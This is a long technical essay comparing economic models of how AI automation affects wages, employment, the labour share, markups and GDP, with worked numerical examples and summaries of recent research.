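In an example from Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners of capital spend 20 cents. If labour's share of income drops from 60 to 5 percent and nobody invests the owners' savings, GDP falls by 48 percent even though the economy could produce far more. Imas thinks a fall in GDP is unlikely, because people keep finding new things to buy and governments would step in. He does expect weak demand to slow growth.

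With the same spending rates, each percentage point of GDP that moves from workers to owners cuts consumption by 0.7 percent of GDP. The labour share falls by 3.9 points in the substantial scenario, which would cut consumption by about 2.7 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, the cut would be about 10 percent of GDP.

Investment, by contrast, would increase demand. To build the extra capital in the substantial scenario, firms would need to invest another 12 to 14 percent of GDP a year, several times the lost consumption. Some of that would go abroad, for example on imported chips, but much would pay builders and electricians in the all-other group. Several reviewers asked Anthropic to make clearer that the model leaves out the demand created by building data centres. If that investment happens, total spending before 2030 could well be higher than the model assumes.

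*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models the risk that firms expect weak sales and do not invest. Automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to owners, who save much of theirs. If the government and central bank do not respond, consumption falls, firms cut investment, and output drops even though productivity has risen. In the running example, GDP would then be lower and unemployment higher than the table shows. The all-other group would suffer too, because restaurants and shops with fewer customers would post fewer of the vacancies that displaced workers need to get back into work.

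Individual firms have little reason to limit automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that sell to each other's workers. Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI does the same work for $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating. The displaced worker recovers $30 of income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in the industry, which therefore loses $35 of sales. If ten firms share the loss equally, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of it. With a very large number of firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them together. The excess is largest if owners spend nothing in the industry, but in the model some remains even when they do.

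A central bank can offset weak demand by cutting interest rates, and in Fornaro and Wolf's model this turns the slump into a boom. It also raises inflation, because full employment requires lower real wages, and if employers do not cut pay, prices have to rise instead. Brault and colleagues add that a central bank cannot direct spending to the sector that is losing jobs. Lower rates also raise demand in the unaffected sector, which is already short of workers, and push up its prices. For AI changes that raise output by the same amount, restoring full employment takes a rate cut of 1.48 percentage points if AI assists workers and 3.34 points if it replaces them.

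## Testing the two-group split against finer models

The two-group model gives every cognitive worker the same wage and the same chance of having to move. Other economists have built finer models, some with dozens of occupations and some in which people in the same occupation have different skills. Comparing these with the two-group model shows which of its results depend on the coarse split and how much outcomes vary within each group.

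### Ninety-seven occupations

Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, model the Australian economy with 45 industries and 97 occupations. For each task, firms choose the cheapest of three methods: a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment that runs AI. How well AI does a task varies randomly within each occupation, around a level based on ratings from Jobs and Skills Australia. This government agency used language models to score how far AI could assist with or automate each occupation's tasks. The results describe the economy after roughly two decades, once adjustment is complete, and the model has no unemployment.

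In the main simulation, firms use AI for 56 percent of the tasks that people do now, compared with 12 percent in the substantial scenario, and GDP rises by 29.8 percent. The table shows the effect on jobs, in thousands of workers.

| Occupation group | Change if output stayed the same | Change because output grows | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | −949 | +992 | +42 |
| Professionals | −1,792 | +1,713 | −78 |
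| Clerical and administrative | −629 | +441 | −187 |
| Sales | −177 | +154 | −23 |
| Technicians and trades | −513 | +638 | +124 |
| Community and personal services | −228 | +224 | −4 |
| Machine operators and drivers | −259 | +334 | +75 |
| Labourers | −133 | +185 | +52 |

The first four rows correspond roughly to the cognitive group. Together they lose about 247,000 jobs, or 1.4 percent of a workforce of 17.3 million, and the other four rows gain the same number. Workers therefore move in the direction the two-group model predicts. Of the 293,000 jobs that shift among the eight groups, 247,000 move between cognitive and other work, so the split also captures most of the movement.

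The assumption that AI does not affect the all-other group's tasks holds up less well. About a quarter of the labour that AI saves in the Australian model is in the last four rows. This helps explain why so few people change group in that model, since fewer have to move when AI saves labour in both groups. Workers in the model also respond only partly to differences in pay, because many lack the qualifications for other occupations. By comparison, with 9.1 percent of tasks automated, no new tasks and American group sizes, the two-group formula predicts that more than 3 percent of workers would change group.

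The automation share differs even more. Korinek and colleagues fix it in advance, but the Australian model derives it from the cost of each method. In that model, only 16 percent of the work that firms do with AI is automation, and the share stays between 9 and 22 percent when Lennox and Dixon change their assumptions about how AI's productivity varies across tasks. Using 16 percent in the substantial scenario would cut the share of workers who have to change group from 3.0 to about 1.4 percent.

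Neither the 16 percent nor the 75 percent in the substantial scenario is well established. The 75 percent comes from records of Claude use, and people tend to delegate the work that suits AI best. The Australian ratings describe what AI could do, and Lennox and Dixon concede that nobody has systematically checked such ratings against what firms later adopt.

Individual occupations vary far more than the group totals. Employment falls by as much as 22 percent in some lower-skilled office jobs and rises by up to 13 percent in some blue-collar ones. Delivery driving is an exception among blue-collar occupations and shrinks because it is one of the most automatable. The two-group model would count delivery drivers among the winners.

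Real wages rise in nearly every occupation. Clerical workers gain least, and keyboard operators lose slightly. The Gini index of average pay across occupations rises only a little, from 0.155 to 0.163, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1. Lennox and Dixon think the growing share of income going to capital matters more for inequality. The labour share falls from 60.0 to 52.4 percent. It also falls in the two-group model. Household consumption rises by only 16.2 percent, little more than half as much as GDP, because the economy must keep investing more to maintain its larger stock of equipment.

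They emphasise that work changes within occupations much more than people move between them. Tasks that make up about two thirds of all current work switch from a person working without AI to one of the AI methods. This share includes cases such as a clerk who drafts the same letters as before with an AI assistant, so it measures how widely AI spreads through jobs, not how many workers will need new skills. More than two thirds of the switched work returns to the same occupations, where people do it with AI.

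### When displaced workers compete for other jobs

Workers who lose tasks to automation look for other work and push down pay where they find it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) estimate this effect in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, which follows 500 groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. Their propagation matrix records how strongly a loss of tasks in one group affects the wages of each of the others. They attribute 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure to falling relative wages among workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

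The two-group model has one such spillover, from the cognitive group to the all-other group. In the extreme scenario, the arriving workers eventually cut the all-other group's pay gain from 34 percent to about 6 percent. The model cannot show which workers in that group face the new competition. A displaced office worker is more likely to apply for work in a hotel than on an oil rig, so the loss will be uneven.

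Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, give a formula for the size of these effects. Let $\eta$ be the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers within an occupation, $\theta$ the elasticity of demand for the occupation's output, and $\kappa$ a measure of how easily workers change occupation. If better machines change the unit cost $c$ of occupation 1 relative to occupation 2, the relative wage changes by

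$$\Delta\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2}=\frac{\eta-\theta}{\eta+\kappa-1}\;\Delta\ln\frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

The numerator determines the direction of the wage change. Cheaper production lowers the occupation's relative wage if firms replace workers with machines more readily than customers buy extra output ($\eta>\theta$), and raises it if customers respond more strongly. The denominator affects how large the gap becomes. For example, if $\eta$ is 3, $\theta$ is 1.5 and the log of relative cost falls by 0.10, the relative wage falls by 3.7 percent when $\kappa$ is 2 but by only 1.2 percent when $\kappa$ is 10, because more of the affected workers leave and the loss is spread to people elsewhere. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the gap disappears, as it does in the two-group model once workers have finished moving.

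Carpena and Galle use past shifts of demographic groups between occupations to estimate how easily workers change occupation. Workers typically move more easily among routine occupations, or among non-routine ones, than between the two kinds. Mobility also tends to fall with age. In the two-group model, all cognitive workers find it equally hard to move, so the model probably understates older workers' losses.

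In the model, language models raise wages in every occupation. Administrative service workers and scientific technicians gain least, because AI can do much of their work and substitutes for them fairly easily. In a version with unemployment and flexible hours, average real income rises by 8.7 percent. Half of that gain comes from longer hours and higher employment, which a model with a fixed labour supply leaves out. People on lower incomes tend to gain more.

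These results agree with the two-group model about which kinds of work gain least. They do not include the fall in cognitive pay relative to the no-AI path, because that fall happens during the years of adjustment, and Carpena and Galle compare economies before and after those years. AI is too new for them to estimate from data how well it substitutes for workers, so they use values from other research.

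### A model in which workers move towards AI

Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, predicts movement in the opposite direction. The study uses a 2 percent sample of German employment records from 1998 to 2021, covering 34 occupations. It sorts workers into four types by their pay in different occupations and their moves between them, and uses a language model to classify which tasks AI can automate. The largest predicted flow is out of manufacturing and construction, the occupations least exposed to AI, and into business, law and administration, the most exposed.

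The assumptions about AI and about demand explain this result. AI does the automated tasks at no cost, and workers spend all the time they save on their remaining tasks. If AI takes over a fraction $x$ of an occupation's tasks, each worker produces $1/(1-x)$ times as much. The extra output lowers its price by an amount that depends on $\theta$. Before anyone moves, the wage in occupation 1 relative to occupation 2 therefore changes by the factor

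$$\left(\frac{1-x_2}{1-x_1}\right)^{1-1/\theta}$$

Koca estimates that AI can automate 59 percent of tasks in business management and 21 percent in food production. With $\theta$ at 1.78, Koca's value, the relative wage of business managers rises by 33 percent, so workers move towards the occupation where AI can automate more tasks. With $\theta$ at 0.5, the value that Korinek and his co-authors use, that relative wage falls by 48 percent and workers would move away from it.

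Changing the elasticity alone would not reverse the two-group result. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment grows only if the elasticity exceeds 3.6, because automation moves income to the owners of capital and each use of AI saves a limited amount. The threshold falls as the saving grows. If the log gain per task were 1.6, the estimate from Claude conversations, the threshold would be 1.74, just below the elasticity of 1.78. Cognitive employment would grow only if AI makes tasks far cheaper than the substantial scenario assumes and buyers also switch easily to the cheaper output.

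The two elasticities also describe groups of different sizes, since the 1.78 comes from a study of 30 American occupations and the 0.5 from an estimate for three broad groups. Buyers probably switch more easily between narrow occupations than between broad groups, so a low elasticity suits the two-group model and a higher one suits a model of 34 occupations.

The German records also show that generalists, who do about equally well in many occupations, lose less by switching than specialists, who give up their advantage if they leave. People in the most exposed jobs lose the most. Leaving business management brings a loss equivalent to about a year's average pay, compared with about a fifth of a year's pay for leaving gardening. In the American data that Korinek and his co-authors used, managers and professionals also left cognitive work less often than sales and office workers did, although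 the two-group model treats them all alike.

Koca compares these results with Danish work by Smeets, Tian and Traiberman, who set the elasticity between sectors at 0.2. In their model, low-income workers are worse off and middle-income workers gain most. Their measure of AI exposure and their treatment of productivity also differ, so the elasticity may not explain the whole difference in results.

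### Two jobs with equal exposure

AI can affect pay differently in two occupations even if it can do the same share of the work in each. The insurer from the earlier example employs claims adjusters and correspondence clerks. Both spend half their day drafting letters, so both have an exposure of 50 percent. Adjusters spend the other half assessing damage, and clerks spend it sorting paper post.

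Each job requires both tasks, so the firm cannot hire someone only to assess damage. Suppose the hourly wage is the geometric mean of what an hour of each task is worth. AI then takes over the letters completely, and workers spend the whole day assessing damage.

| | Claims adjuster | Correspondence clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour drafting letters | $20 | $20 |
| Value of an hour on the other task | $30 | $14 |
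| Exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Hourly wage before AI | $24.49 | $16.73 |
| Hourly wage after AI | $30.00 | $14.00 |
| Change | +22% | −16% |

The adjuster gains because AI removes the less valuable half of the job, while the clerk loses because AI removes the more valuable half. If the extra work both can now do also lowered prices enough to reduce all wages by 10 percent, the adjuster would still be 10 percent ahead and the clerk 25 percent behind. The two-group model puts both jobs in the cognitive group, so it gives them the same wage and the same wage change.

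*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) finds this pattern in four decades of American data. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks kept the more demanding part of their job, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. The reverse happened to inventory clerks, who kept the simpler part. Pay and employment moved in opposite directions because fewer people qualify for a more demanding job. In the two-group model, AI lowers cognitive pay and employment together, so using the model to infer pay changes from job counts could give the wrong direction for a single occupation.

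Technology can also lower pay without changing the number of jobs, as in a model by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) where it standardises tasks. Korinek and colleagues cite this model among the work that includes detail their own model leaves out.

### Two people in the same job

In practice, adjusters differ in what they do well. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate these differences and use them to project the effect of AI on individual pay. In their model, a worker's log wage changes by

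$$\Delta\ln w=\Delta\mu_o+x_o\,(\bar s-s)$$

Here $x_o$ is the share of the occupation's working time spent on the automated task, $s$ is the log of the worker's skill at that task, and $\bar s$ is the worker's time-weighted average log skill at the remaining tasks. The term $\Delta\mu_o$ includes everything that affects the whole occupation, such as cheaper production, the loss of tasks to machines and changes in the price of its output. In the insurance example, $\Delta\mu_o$ is zero and the adjuster's gain is 0.5 × (ln 30 − ln 20), or 0.20.

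Suppose another adjuster writes letters worth $45 an hour but assesses damage worth $25 an hour. Before AI, this adjuster earns $33.54 an hour, more than the colleague in the table. After AI, the adjuster's wage falls 25 percent to $25, while the typical worker in the occupation gains 22 percent. High exposure can therefore lead to large wage gains or large losses.

To estimate skills, Freund and Mann follow the wages and occupations of 6,033 Americans from 1979 to 2018. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their engineering wage shows how well they code, and their wage as an economist, which also depends on writing, shows how well they write. Freund and Mann sort about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 kinds of task and use a language model to estimate how people in each occupation divide their time. A single kind of task takes up more than half the working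 time in only 2 percent of occupations, so most jobs leave people something to do when AI takes over one task.

In an example from Freund and Mann's slides, workers in an occupation divide their time between four tasks in the proportions 20, 40, 10 and 30 percent. When a machine takes over the first task, the other three grow to 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent of working time. Workers who are good at those three tasks gain, and workers whose strength was the first task lose.

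They then automate part of each kind of task, in proportion to the share of it that Eloundou and colleagues rated fully automatable. Moderate exposure raises pay on average because people spend more time on what they do best, while high exposure lowers it because machines take over those tasks. The average effect along the pay scale is small, between about −1 and +3 percent, and low earners gain more than high earners. The largest gains and losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations.

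Many of the stayers whose pay falls have no better option, because their next-best occupations use the same skills and pay there falls too. In the two-group model, by contrast, workers who change group move to better pay. Some people could therefore lose much more than the model's small fall in average cognitive pay suggests, even if nobody loses a job.

Freund and Mann reported different losers in an earlier version of this research, dated August 2025. In that version, people who specialised in processing information left office jobs and lost pay, while colleagues who were better with customers or at coordinating work stayed and gained. People who had lacked the skills for these jobs but could now move into them gained most. The earlier version held the price of each occupation's output fixed, and the 2026 version lets prices adjust. In both versions, AI hurts people whose strength lies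 in the automated task, but the results are less reliable on whether those people stay or leave.

In this model, the return to analytical skill falls, while the returns to social skill and skilled manual work rise. The gain for skilled trades agrees with the two-group model, in which electricians and builders do well. The two-group model cannot show the difference in prospects between analysts and people who mainly deal with clients, because it puts all cognitive workers in one group with one wage.

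Several assumptions probably affect the size of the results. Skills never change, so nobody retrains. The estimates come from a single generation, and machines are only just good enough to be worth using, which keeps the gain from cheaper production small. Language models estimated the time people spend on each task, although a German survey of workers' self-reported time gave similar results.

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) estimate how workers build up several kinds of skill and choose occupations. Alongside automation and augmentation, they include a third effect of AI called simplification, in which people still do a task but need less skill for it. If AI let every adjuster write letters as well as the best writer, the insurer would still pay people to write, but the best writer would lose the premium for doing it well. In their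 model, AI raises average wages by 21 percent and substantially reduces inequality, and simplification accounts for all of that reduction. The automation share in the two-group model cannot represent simplification, because that model has no skill differences for AI to reduce.

### Exposure concentrated in a few tasks

An average exposure score also does not show how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole and colleagues use CVs and job advertisements to measure exposure for each occupation, firm and year from 2010 to 2023. They find that firms want fewer workers in occupations with higher average exposure. But for a given average, demand is higher if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

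Two jobs with ten equally long tasks can both have an average exposure of 30 percent but differ in how that exposure is spread. In the first job, AI can fully do three tasks and cannot help with the other seven. In the second, it can do 30 percent of every task. A worker in the first job can move all the time saved to the seven unaffected tasks, where their work is worth as much as before. A worker in the second job has no unaffected task to move to. The claims adjuster in the insurance example has the first, concentrated kind of exposure.

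Hampole and colleagues find small effects on total employment. Employment in exposed occupations falls relative to others, but firms that use AI become more productive and hire more people overall. This agrees with the two-group model, in which growth in output makes up for much of the work that AI takes over. Their data mostly cover older machine-learning systems, which could do fewer tasks than current models.

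A modeller could keep the two groups and still use the result from Hampole and colleagues by calculating each occupation's average exposure and how much exposure varies across its tasks. That would identify the occupations where the average is most likely to overstate job losses. It would still miss differences between people, since all workers in their model start out identical.

### What the coarse model can and cannot show

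The finer models barely test the two-group model's unemployment figures. The models of Lennox and Dixon and Koca do not project unemployment, and the version by Carpena and Galle that includes it compares economies before the change with economies after it, when employment has risen. The table therefore covers jobs, pay and the division of income. Its middle column shows the substantial scenario.

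| | Two-group model | Finer models |
|---|---|---|
| *What it gets right* | | |
| Direction of movement | From cognitive to other work | The same in Lennox and Dixon; the opposite in Koca, where AI costs nothing and buyers switch easily |
| Labour share | Falls from 60% to 56% | Falls from 60% to 52% in Lennox and Dixon, with much more AI use |
| *What it gets roughly right* | | |
| Workers who change group | 3.0% | 1.4% in Lennox and Dixon, with less automation |
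| Who gains more | The lower-paid group | Low earners in Freund and Mann and Carpena and Galle; pay level matters little in Lennox and Dixon |
| *What it cannot show* | | |
| Jobs by occupation | −4.8% for all cognitive work | From −22% to +13% in Lennox and Dixon |
| Who loses in an exposed job | Everyone has the same wage, 0.3% below the no-AI path in 2030 | People whose strength is the automated task lose, and some colleagues gain, in Freund and Mann |
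| Who can move without a large loss | All cognitive workers face the same difficulty | Generalists in Koca; younger workers in Carpena and Galle |
| Pay and jobs in one occupation | Fall together | Moved in opposite directions in Autor and Thompson's data |

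## Relaxing perfect competition and the fixed supply of labour

Most models that describe workers in more detail than the two-group model still assume perfect competition and a fixed supply of labour. If competition is imperfect, part of the gain from AI can go to someone other than workers and the owners of machines. If the supply of labour can change, GDP changes more than wages do.

### Where competition enters

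The model of Korinek and colleagues relies on perfect competition at four steps of the calculation: goods sell at cost, firms give each task to the cheaper of labour and capital, the wage equals labour's marginal product, and wages and the rent on capital use up all income.

The model assumes full perfect competition only for goods, because cognitive pay falls too slowly to keep everyone employed. People who keep their jobs still earn what they add to output, except that the simulation allows cognitive firms a profit when their workers add more than the slow-moving wage. This profit never exceeds half a percent of GDP.

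### Sellers who charge above cost

A markup is the ratio of a good's price to its cost. If every firm charges a markup $M$, profit is a share $1-1/M$ of income, and workers and owners of capital divide the rest. A constant markup lowers the level of wages but does not affect their percentage changes. In Yango, the markup is constant and working-age households receive the profits as dividends, so the profits return to workers.

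If the markup rises as AI spreads, less of the gain is left for wages and capital. With $s_L$ and $s_K$ now standing for shares of cost,

$$s_L\,\Delta\ln w+s_K\,\Delta\ln r\approx\Delta\ln\text{TFP}-\Delta\ln M$$

In the substantial scenario, the TFP gain is 0.032. If sellers raised their markup from 10 to 12 percent above cost, $\Delta\ln M$ would be 0.018, and more than half of the gain would go to profit.

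The earlier insurer example shows how this affects the workers whose tasks AI cannot do. The insurer's software drafts 0.9 letters an hour and lowers the cost of a letter from $20 to $11.11. Customers spend $1,000 on claims in every case.

| Who keeps the saving on letters | Price of a settled claim | Workers' pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software, workers draft the letters | $17.36 | $644 | $0 |
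| Customers, through lower prices | $15.51 | $454 | $0 |
| The insurer | $17.36 | $406 | $106 |
| The software supplier, charging $20 a letter | $17.36 | $429 | $95 |

Workers earned $429 of the original $644 by assessing damage and visiting claimants. If customers get the saving, they buy more claims, and pay for this work rises by $25. If the insurer keeps the saving, the number of claims stays the same and pay for this work falls by $23, because letters are now cheap and the insurer uses somewhat more of them and somewhat less assessment per claim.

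When an industry has only a few sellers, they may also automate for reasons other than cost. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, when an AI system produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating. All the firms expand equally, so none gains market share, but they automate more than they would have for the cost saving alone. The amount of automation that would be best for the firms collectively does not change, so better AI widens the gap between that amount and what they choose, although it can still leave society better off overall.

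### When the AI supplier sets the price

The last row of the insurer table matters most for AI because a few companies develop the leading models. The supplier can charge almost $20 a letter before the insurer goes back to using workers. At that price, software nearly twice as productive as the cut-off requires has the same effect on customers as the "so-so" technologies described earlier. Workers lose the $215 they earned by drafting, and customers buy no more claims than before.

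If AI suppliers kept half of the 3.2 percent gain in the substantial scenario, 1.6 percent would be left for wages and capital. With the rental price of ordinary capital unchanged, the average wage would rise by 0.016/0.6, or 2.7 percent, instead of 5.4 percent.

The rental price does change, however, because firms still need machines for the tasks they take from workers. Let $\pi$ be the share of the gain that suppliers keep. The wage equation becomes

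$$\Delta\ln w\approx(1-\pi)\,m\,d\,a-\frac{s_K}{s_L}\,\Delta\ln r$$

Dearer AI means that firms buy less of the work AI does, so they want less capital. The extra capital they want at an unchanged rental price falls by $\sigma\pi a\,\psi md/s_K$, from 0.172 to 0.147. Dividing by 3.83, as before, gives a rise in the rental price of 0.038, compared with 0.045 when suppliers keep nothing. Then

$$\Delta\ln w\approx0.027-\tfrac{2}{3}\times0.0383=0.0015$$

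Owners of ordinary capital take almost all of the gain that the suppliers don't keep, and the average wage rises by less than 0.2 percent instead of 2.4 percent. If suppliers kept more than about 53 percent of the gain, the wage would fall below the no-AI path. The log gain in GDP would shrink only from 0.086 to 0.078.

This calculation takes the suppliers' profit out of the 0.45 gain per task. If a modeller has already subtracted the price of AI from the gain, the profit is additional to that gain and the original wage equation still holds. Trials that measure only how much faster people work do not subtract the price, so a modeller who uses them has to assume what firms will pay for the AI.

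*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* explains what limits the price. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI is a perfect substitute for one group of workers and a complement to another. A single supplier charges exactly what the first group earns, because firms would hire those workers if AI cost more. Making AI takes both kinds of labour. With $A_a$ for the productivity of AI production, $\alpha$ for the share of AI's cost that goes to complementary workers, and $w_S$ and $w_C$ for the wages of the substitutable and complementary groups, the markup is proportional to

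$$A_a\left(\frac{w_S}{w_C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The markup is therefore larger when AI is cheap to make and when the workers it replaces are well paid.

This also gives the supplier a reason to hold back sales. Each extra unit of AI lowers the wage of the workers it competes with, and so the price the supplier can charge for every unit. Compared with competition among suppliers, a monopoly therefore lowers output and the wages of complementary workers but raises the wages of substitutable workers. In the running example, the closest equivalent to holding back sales is lower adoption.

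In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the markup firms pay on AI falls as it becomes easier for new suppliers to enter the market. The simulation takes ease of entry as an input, although in reality a large profit would attract entrants. The profit that lasts comes from intellectual property held abroad, so it raises foreign incomes and adds nothing to the value of domestic shares. For a country that imports its AI, the 1.6 percent in the calculation above would go abroad every year. The simulation does not yet include companies built around AI that replace whole firms. Such a company would receive all of the displaced firm's sales, which could be far more than a markup on some of that firm's tasks.

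### Employers who can hold down pay

Employers have power over wages when workers cannot easily leave for another job. Suppose an employer who pays 1 percent more attracts $n$ percent more workers. The most profitable wage is then

$$w=\frac{n}{n+1}\times\text{marginal product}$$

With perfect competition, $n$ is infinite and workers earn the full value they add. If $n$ is 4, they earn 80 percent of it. In the bakery, the fourth baker adds $144 a day but would earn $115.20. The owner does not hire more bakers at that wage because attracting another one means raising everyone's pay, which brings the total cost of the extra baker to $144.

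Employer power therefore encourages automation even though it lowers wages. Suppose a machine can do one baker's work for $130 a day. An owner who could hire any number of bakers at $115.20 a day would not buy the machine. An owner with power over wages would buy it, because hiring another baker would add $144 to the daily wage bill. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, compare this kind of employer power to a tax on hiring, which reduces employment and leads to too much automation.

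The percentage changes in wages in the running example would be the same if workers were paid a constant share of their marginal product, but a falling share would alter them. If AI left cognitive workers with fewer other employers and $n$ fell from 4 to 3, their pay would fall from 80 to 75 percent of their marginal product. That is a loss of about 6 percent, more than the average worker gains in the substantial scenario.

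There is some evidence for a fall of this kind. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compare American jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure to generative AI with jobs at the 10th. Higher exposure is associated with a 4.9 percent decline in wages and no detectable change in employment. In a second dataset, built from job postings and employment histories, the decline is 8.7 percent for advertised wages and 10.8 percent for starting wages. Workers in more exposed jobs also move directly between employers much less often.

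If employer power explained all of the 4.9 percent, $n$ would have had to fall from 4 to about 3.2. Fewer moves between employers fit that explanation, but they would also follow if firms had fewer openings. Lower pay with unchanged employment can also arise in a competitive market where people cannot leave their group of occupations. When Korinek and colleagues make cognitive wages fully flexible in the extreme scenario, pay falls by 42 percent and employment by only 1.3 percent. To separate the two explanations, economists would need to measure what workers add to output as well as what they earn.

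### Workers paid above the market rate

Some workers earn more than they could get elsewhere for the same skills. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Rents can come from union contracts, licences, bargaining, or employers who pay extra to keep workers motivated. Acemoglu and Restrepo add rents to a task-based model and find that firms automate the best-paid jobs in each group of workers first, because replacing those workers saves the most money.

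Suppose the insurer's letter writers have a contract that pays them $27 an hour, 35 percent more than the $20 they could earn elsewhere. The original drafting software costs $22.22 a letter, and a worker writes one letter an hour. At a wage of $20, the insurer would not use the software. At $27, it automates and saves $4.78 a letter. The economy loses $2.22 on each letter, because $22.22 of machine time frees an hour of work worth $20.

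Even when the machine costs less than $20, society gains less than the insurer saves, because part of the saving is extra pay merely transferred from the workers. If the software cost $11.11 a letter, the insurer would save $15.89, of which $7 would be the workers' lost rent.

If rents vary within a group of similar workers, automation should cut wages most between the bottom and the top of the group, because the worst-paid have no rents to lose and some of the best-paid hold jobs that machines cannot do. In American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo find the largest wage losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within exposed groups. They also use four signs that a job pays rents: high pay in its industry, high pay in its occupation, large losses for people displaced from it, and few people quitting. By these measures, automation moved workers out of jobs that paid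 about 35 percent more than their next-best option.

These losses explain about a fifth of the fall in exposed groups' relative wages. The cost savings from automation raised TFP by about 3 percent over the 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of that increase, leaving a net gain of 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the running example. By 2030 in the substantial scenario, AI has automated tasks worth 9 percent of pay. If the workers who did those tasks earned 35 percent more than their next-best option, 26 percent of that pay (0.35/1.35) was rent. The lost rent is 2.3 percent of pay, or 1.4 percent of all income, which reduces the TFP gain from 3.2 to 1.8 percent. The loss would be smaller if some displaced workers found other jobs with rents.

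In the competitive model, the split between automation and augmentation has no effect on TFP. The split does affect TFP when workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere, because a worker who uses AI as an assistant keeps the job and the extra pay.

| Automation share | TFP gain without rents | TFP gain with 35 percent rents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 75% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
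| 90% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

The size of the loss depends on whether AI will replace people in high-rent jobs and whether pay is rigid, and nobody yet knows either. Doctors and lawyers owe some of their extra pay to licensing rules, which may also stop firms from handing their work to software. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat rents as fixed, and their argument requires that pay does not fall far enough to save the jobs. If a union and an employer bargained over jobs as well as wages, they would agree to keep everyone whose work was worth more than the saving from the machine.

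Cognitive workers in the running example receive something like a rent while their wage is above the level at which everyone would be employed. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms would respond by automating more tasks. Korinek and colleagues fix the automation share in advance, so in their model slow-moving wages reduce employment but never lead firms to automate more tasks.

### Letting the workforce respond to pay

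The simplest alternative to a fixed supply of labour is to let the workforce, or the hours people work, rise by $\eta$ percent for every 1 percent rise in the average wage:

$$\Delta\ln L=\eta\,\Delta\ln w$$

Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, derive such a rule from people's preferences. In their model, each extra hour is more tiring than the last, and people work until an hour's wage just makes up for the effort. If the burden of the last hour is proportional to total hours raised to the power $\nu$, then $\eta$ is $1/\nu$, so a $\nu$ of 2 gives an $\eta$ of 0.5.

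More workers need more machines. At a given wage and rental price, firms want $\eta\,\Delta\ln w$ more capital than before. Adding this to the demand for capital and replacing $\Delta\ln w$ with the wage equation gives

$$\Delta\ln r\approx\frac{B+\eta\,m\,d\,a}{\varepsilon+\dfrac{\sigma}{s_L}+\eta\,\dfrac{s_K}{s_L}}$$

Here $B$ is the extra capital that firms want when the rental price is unchanged and the workforce is fixed. It is 0.172 in the substantial scenario. Setting $\eta$ to 0.5 raises the numerator from 0.172 to 0.199 and the denominator from 3.83 to 4.17. The rental price then rises by 0.048 instead of 0.045, and the average wage rises by 2.2 percent (0.054 − ⅔ × 0.048) instead of 2.4 percent. The workforce grows by half as much as the wage, 1.1 percent.

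GDP per worker is still the wage divided by the labour share, and total GDP also reflects the additional workers. In the next table, the first two columns of results use the assumed capital supply elasticity of 3, and the last two use an elasticity of 1, at which the average wage falls. All figures are log changes from the no-AI path, multiplied by 100.

| | $\varepsilon=3$, $\eta=0$ | $\varepsilon=3$, $\eta=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1$, $\eta=0$ | $\varepsilon=1$, $\eta=0.5$ |
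|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price | +4.5 | +4.8 | +9.4 | +9.2 |
| Average wage | +2.4 | +2.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Workforce | 0 | +1.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| GDP | +8.6 | +9.6 | +7.0 | +6.7 |

When the wage rises, more people work and GDP gains about a percentage point. When the wage falls, some people stop working, which makes labour scarcer and softens the fall in pay, and GDP gains slightly less.

A shortcut confirms the derivation. Substituting the new rental price into the wage equation and simplifying gives

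$$\Delta\ln w_{\eta}=\Delta\ln w_{0}\times\frac{\varepsilon+\sigma/s_L}{\varepsilon+\sigma/s_L+\eta\,s_K/s_L}$$

where $w_0$ is the wage with a fixed workforce. The fraction is 0.92 when the capital elasticity is 3 and 0.85 when it is 1, which reproduces both wage rows. It is always positive, so the response of the workforce can shrink a rise or a fall in the average wage but can never turn one into the other. The lowest capital elasticity at which the wage still rises is the same whatever the value of $\eta$.

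The exact equations without frictions give the same pattern but different magnitudes. At a capital elasticity of 3, the wage gain falls from 1.7 to 1.6 percent and the log GDP gain rises from 0.085 to 0.092. At an elasticity of 1, the wage loss shrinks from 2.0 to 1.7 percent and the log GDP gain falls from 0.066 to 0.060.

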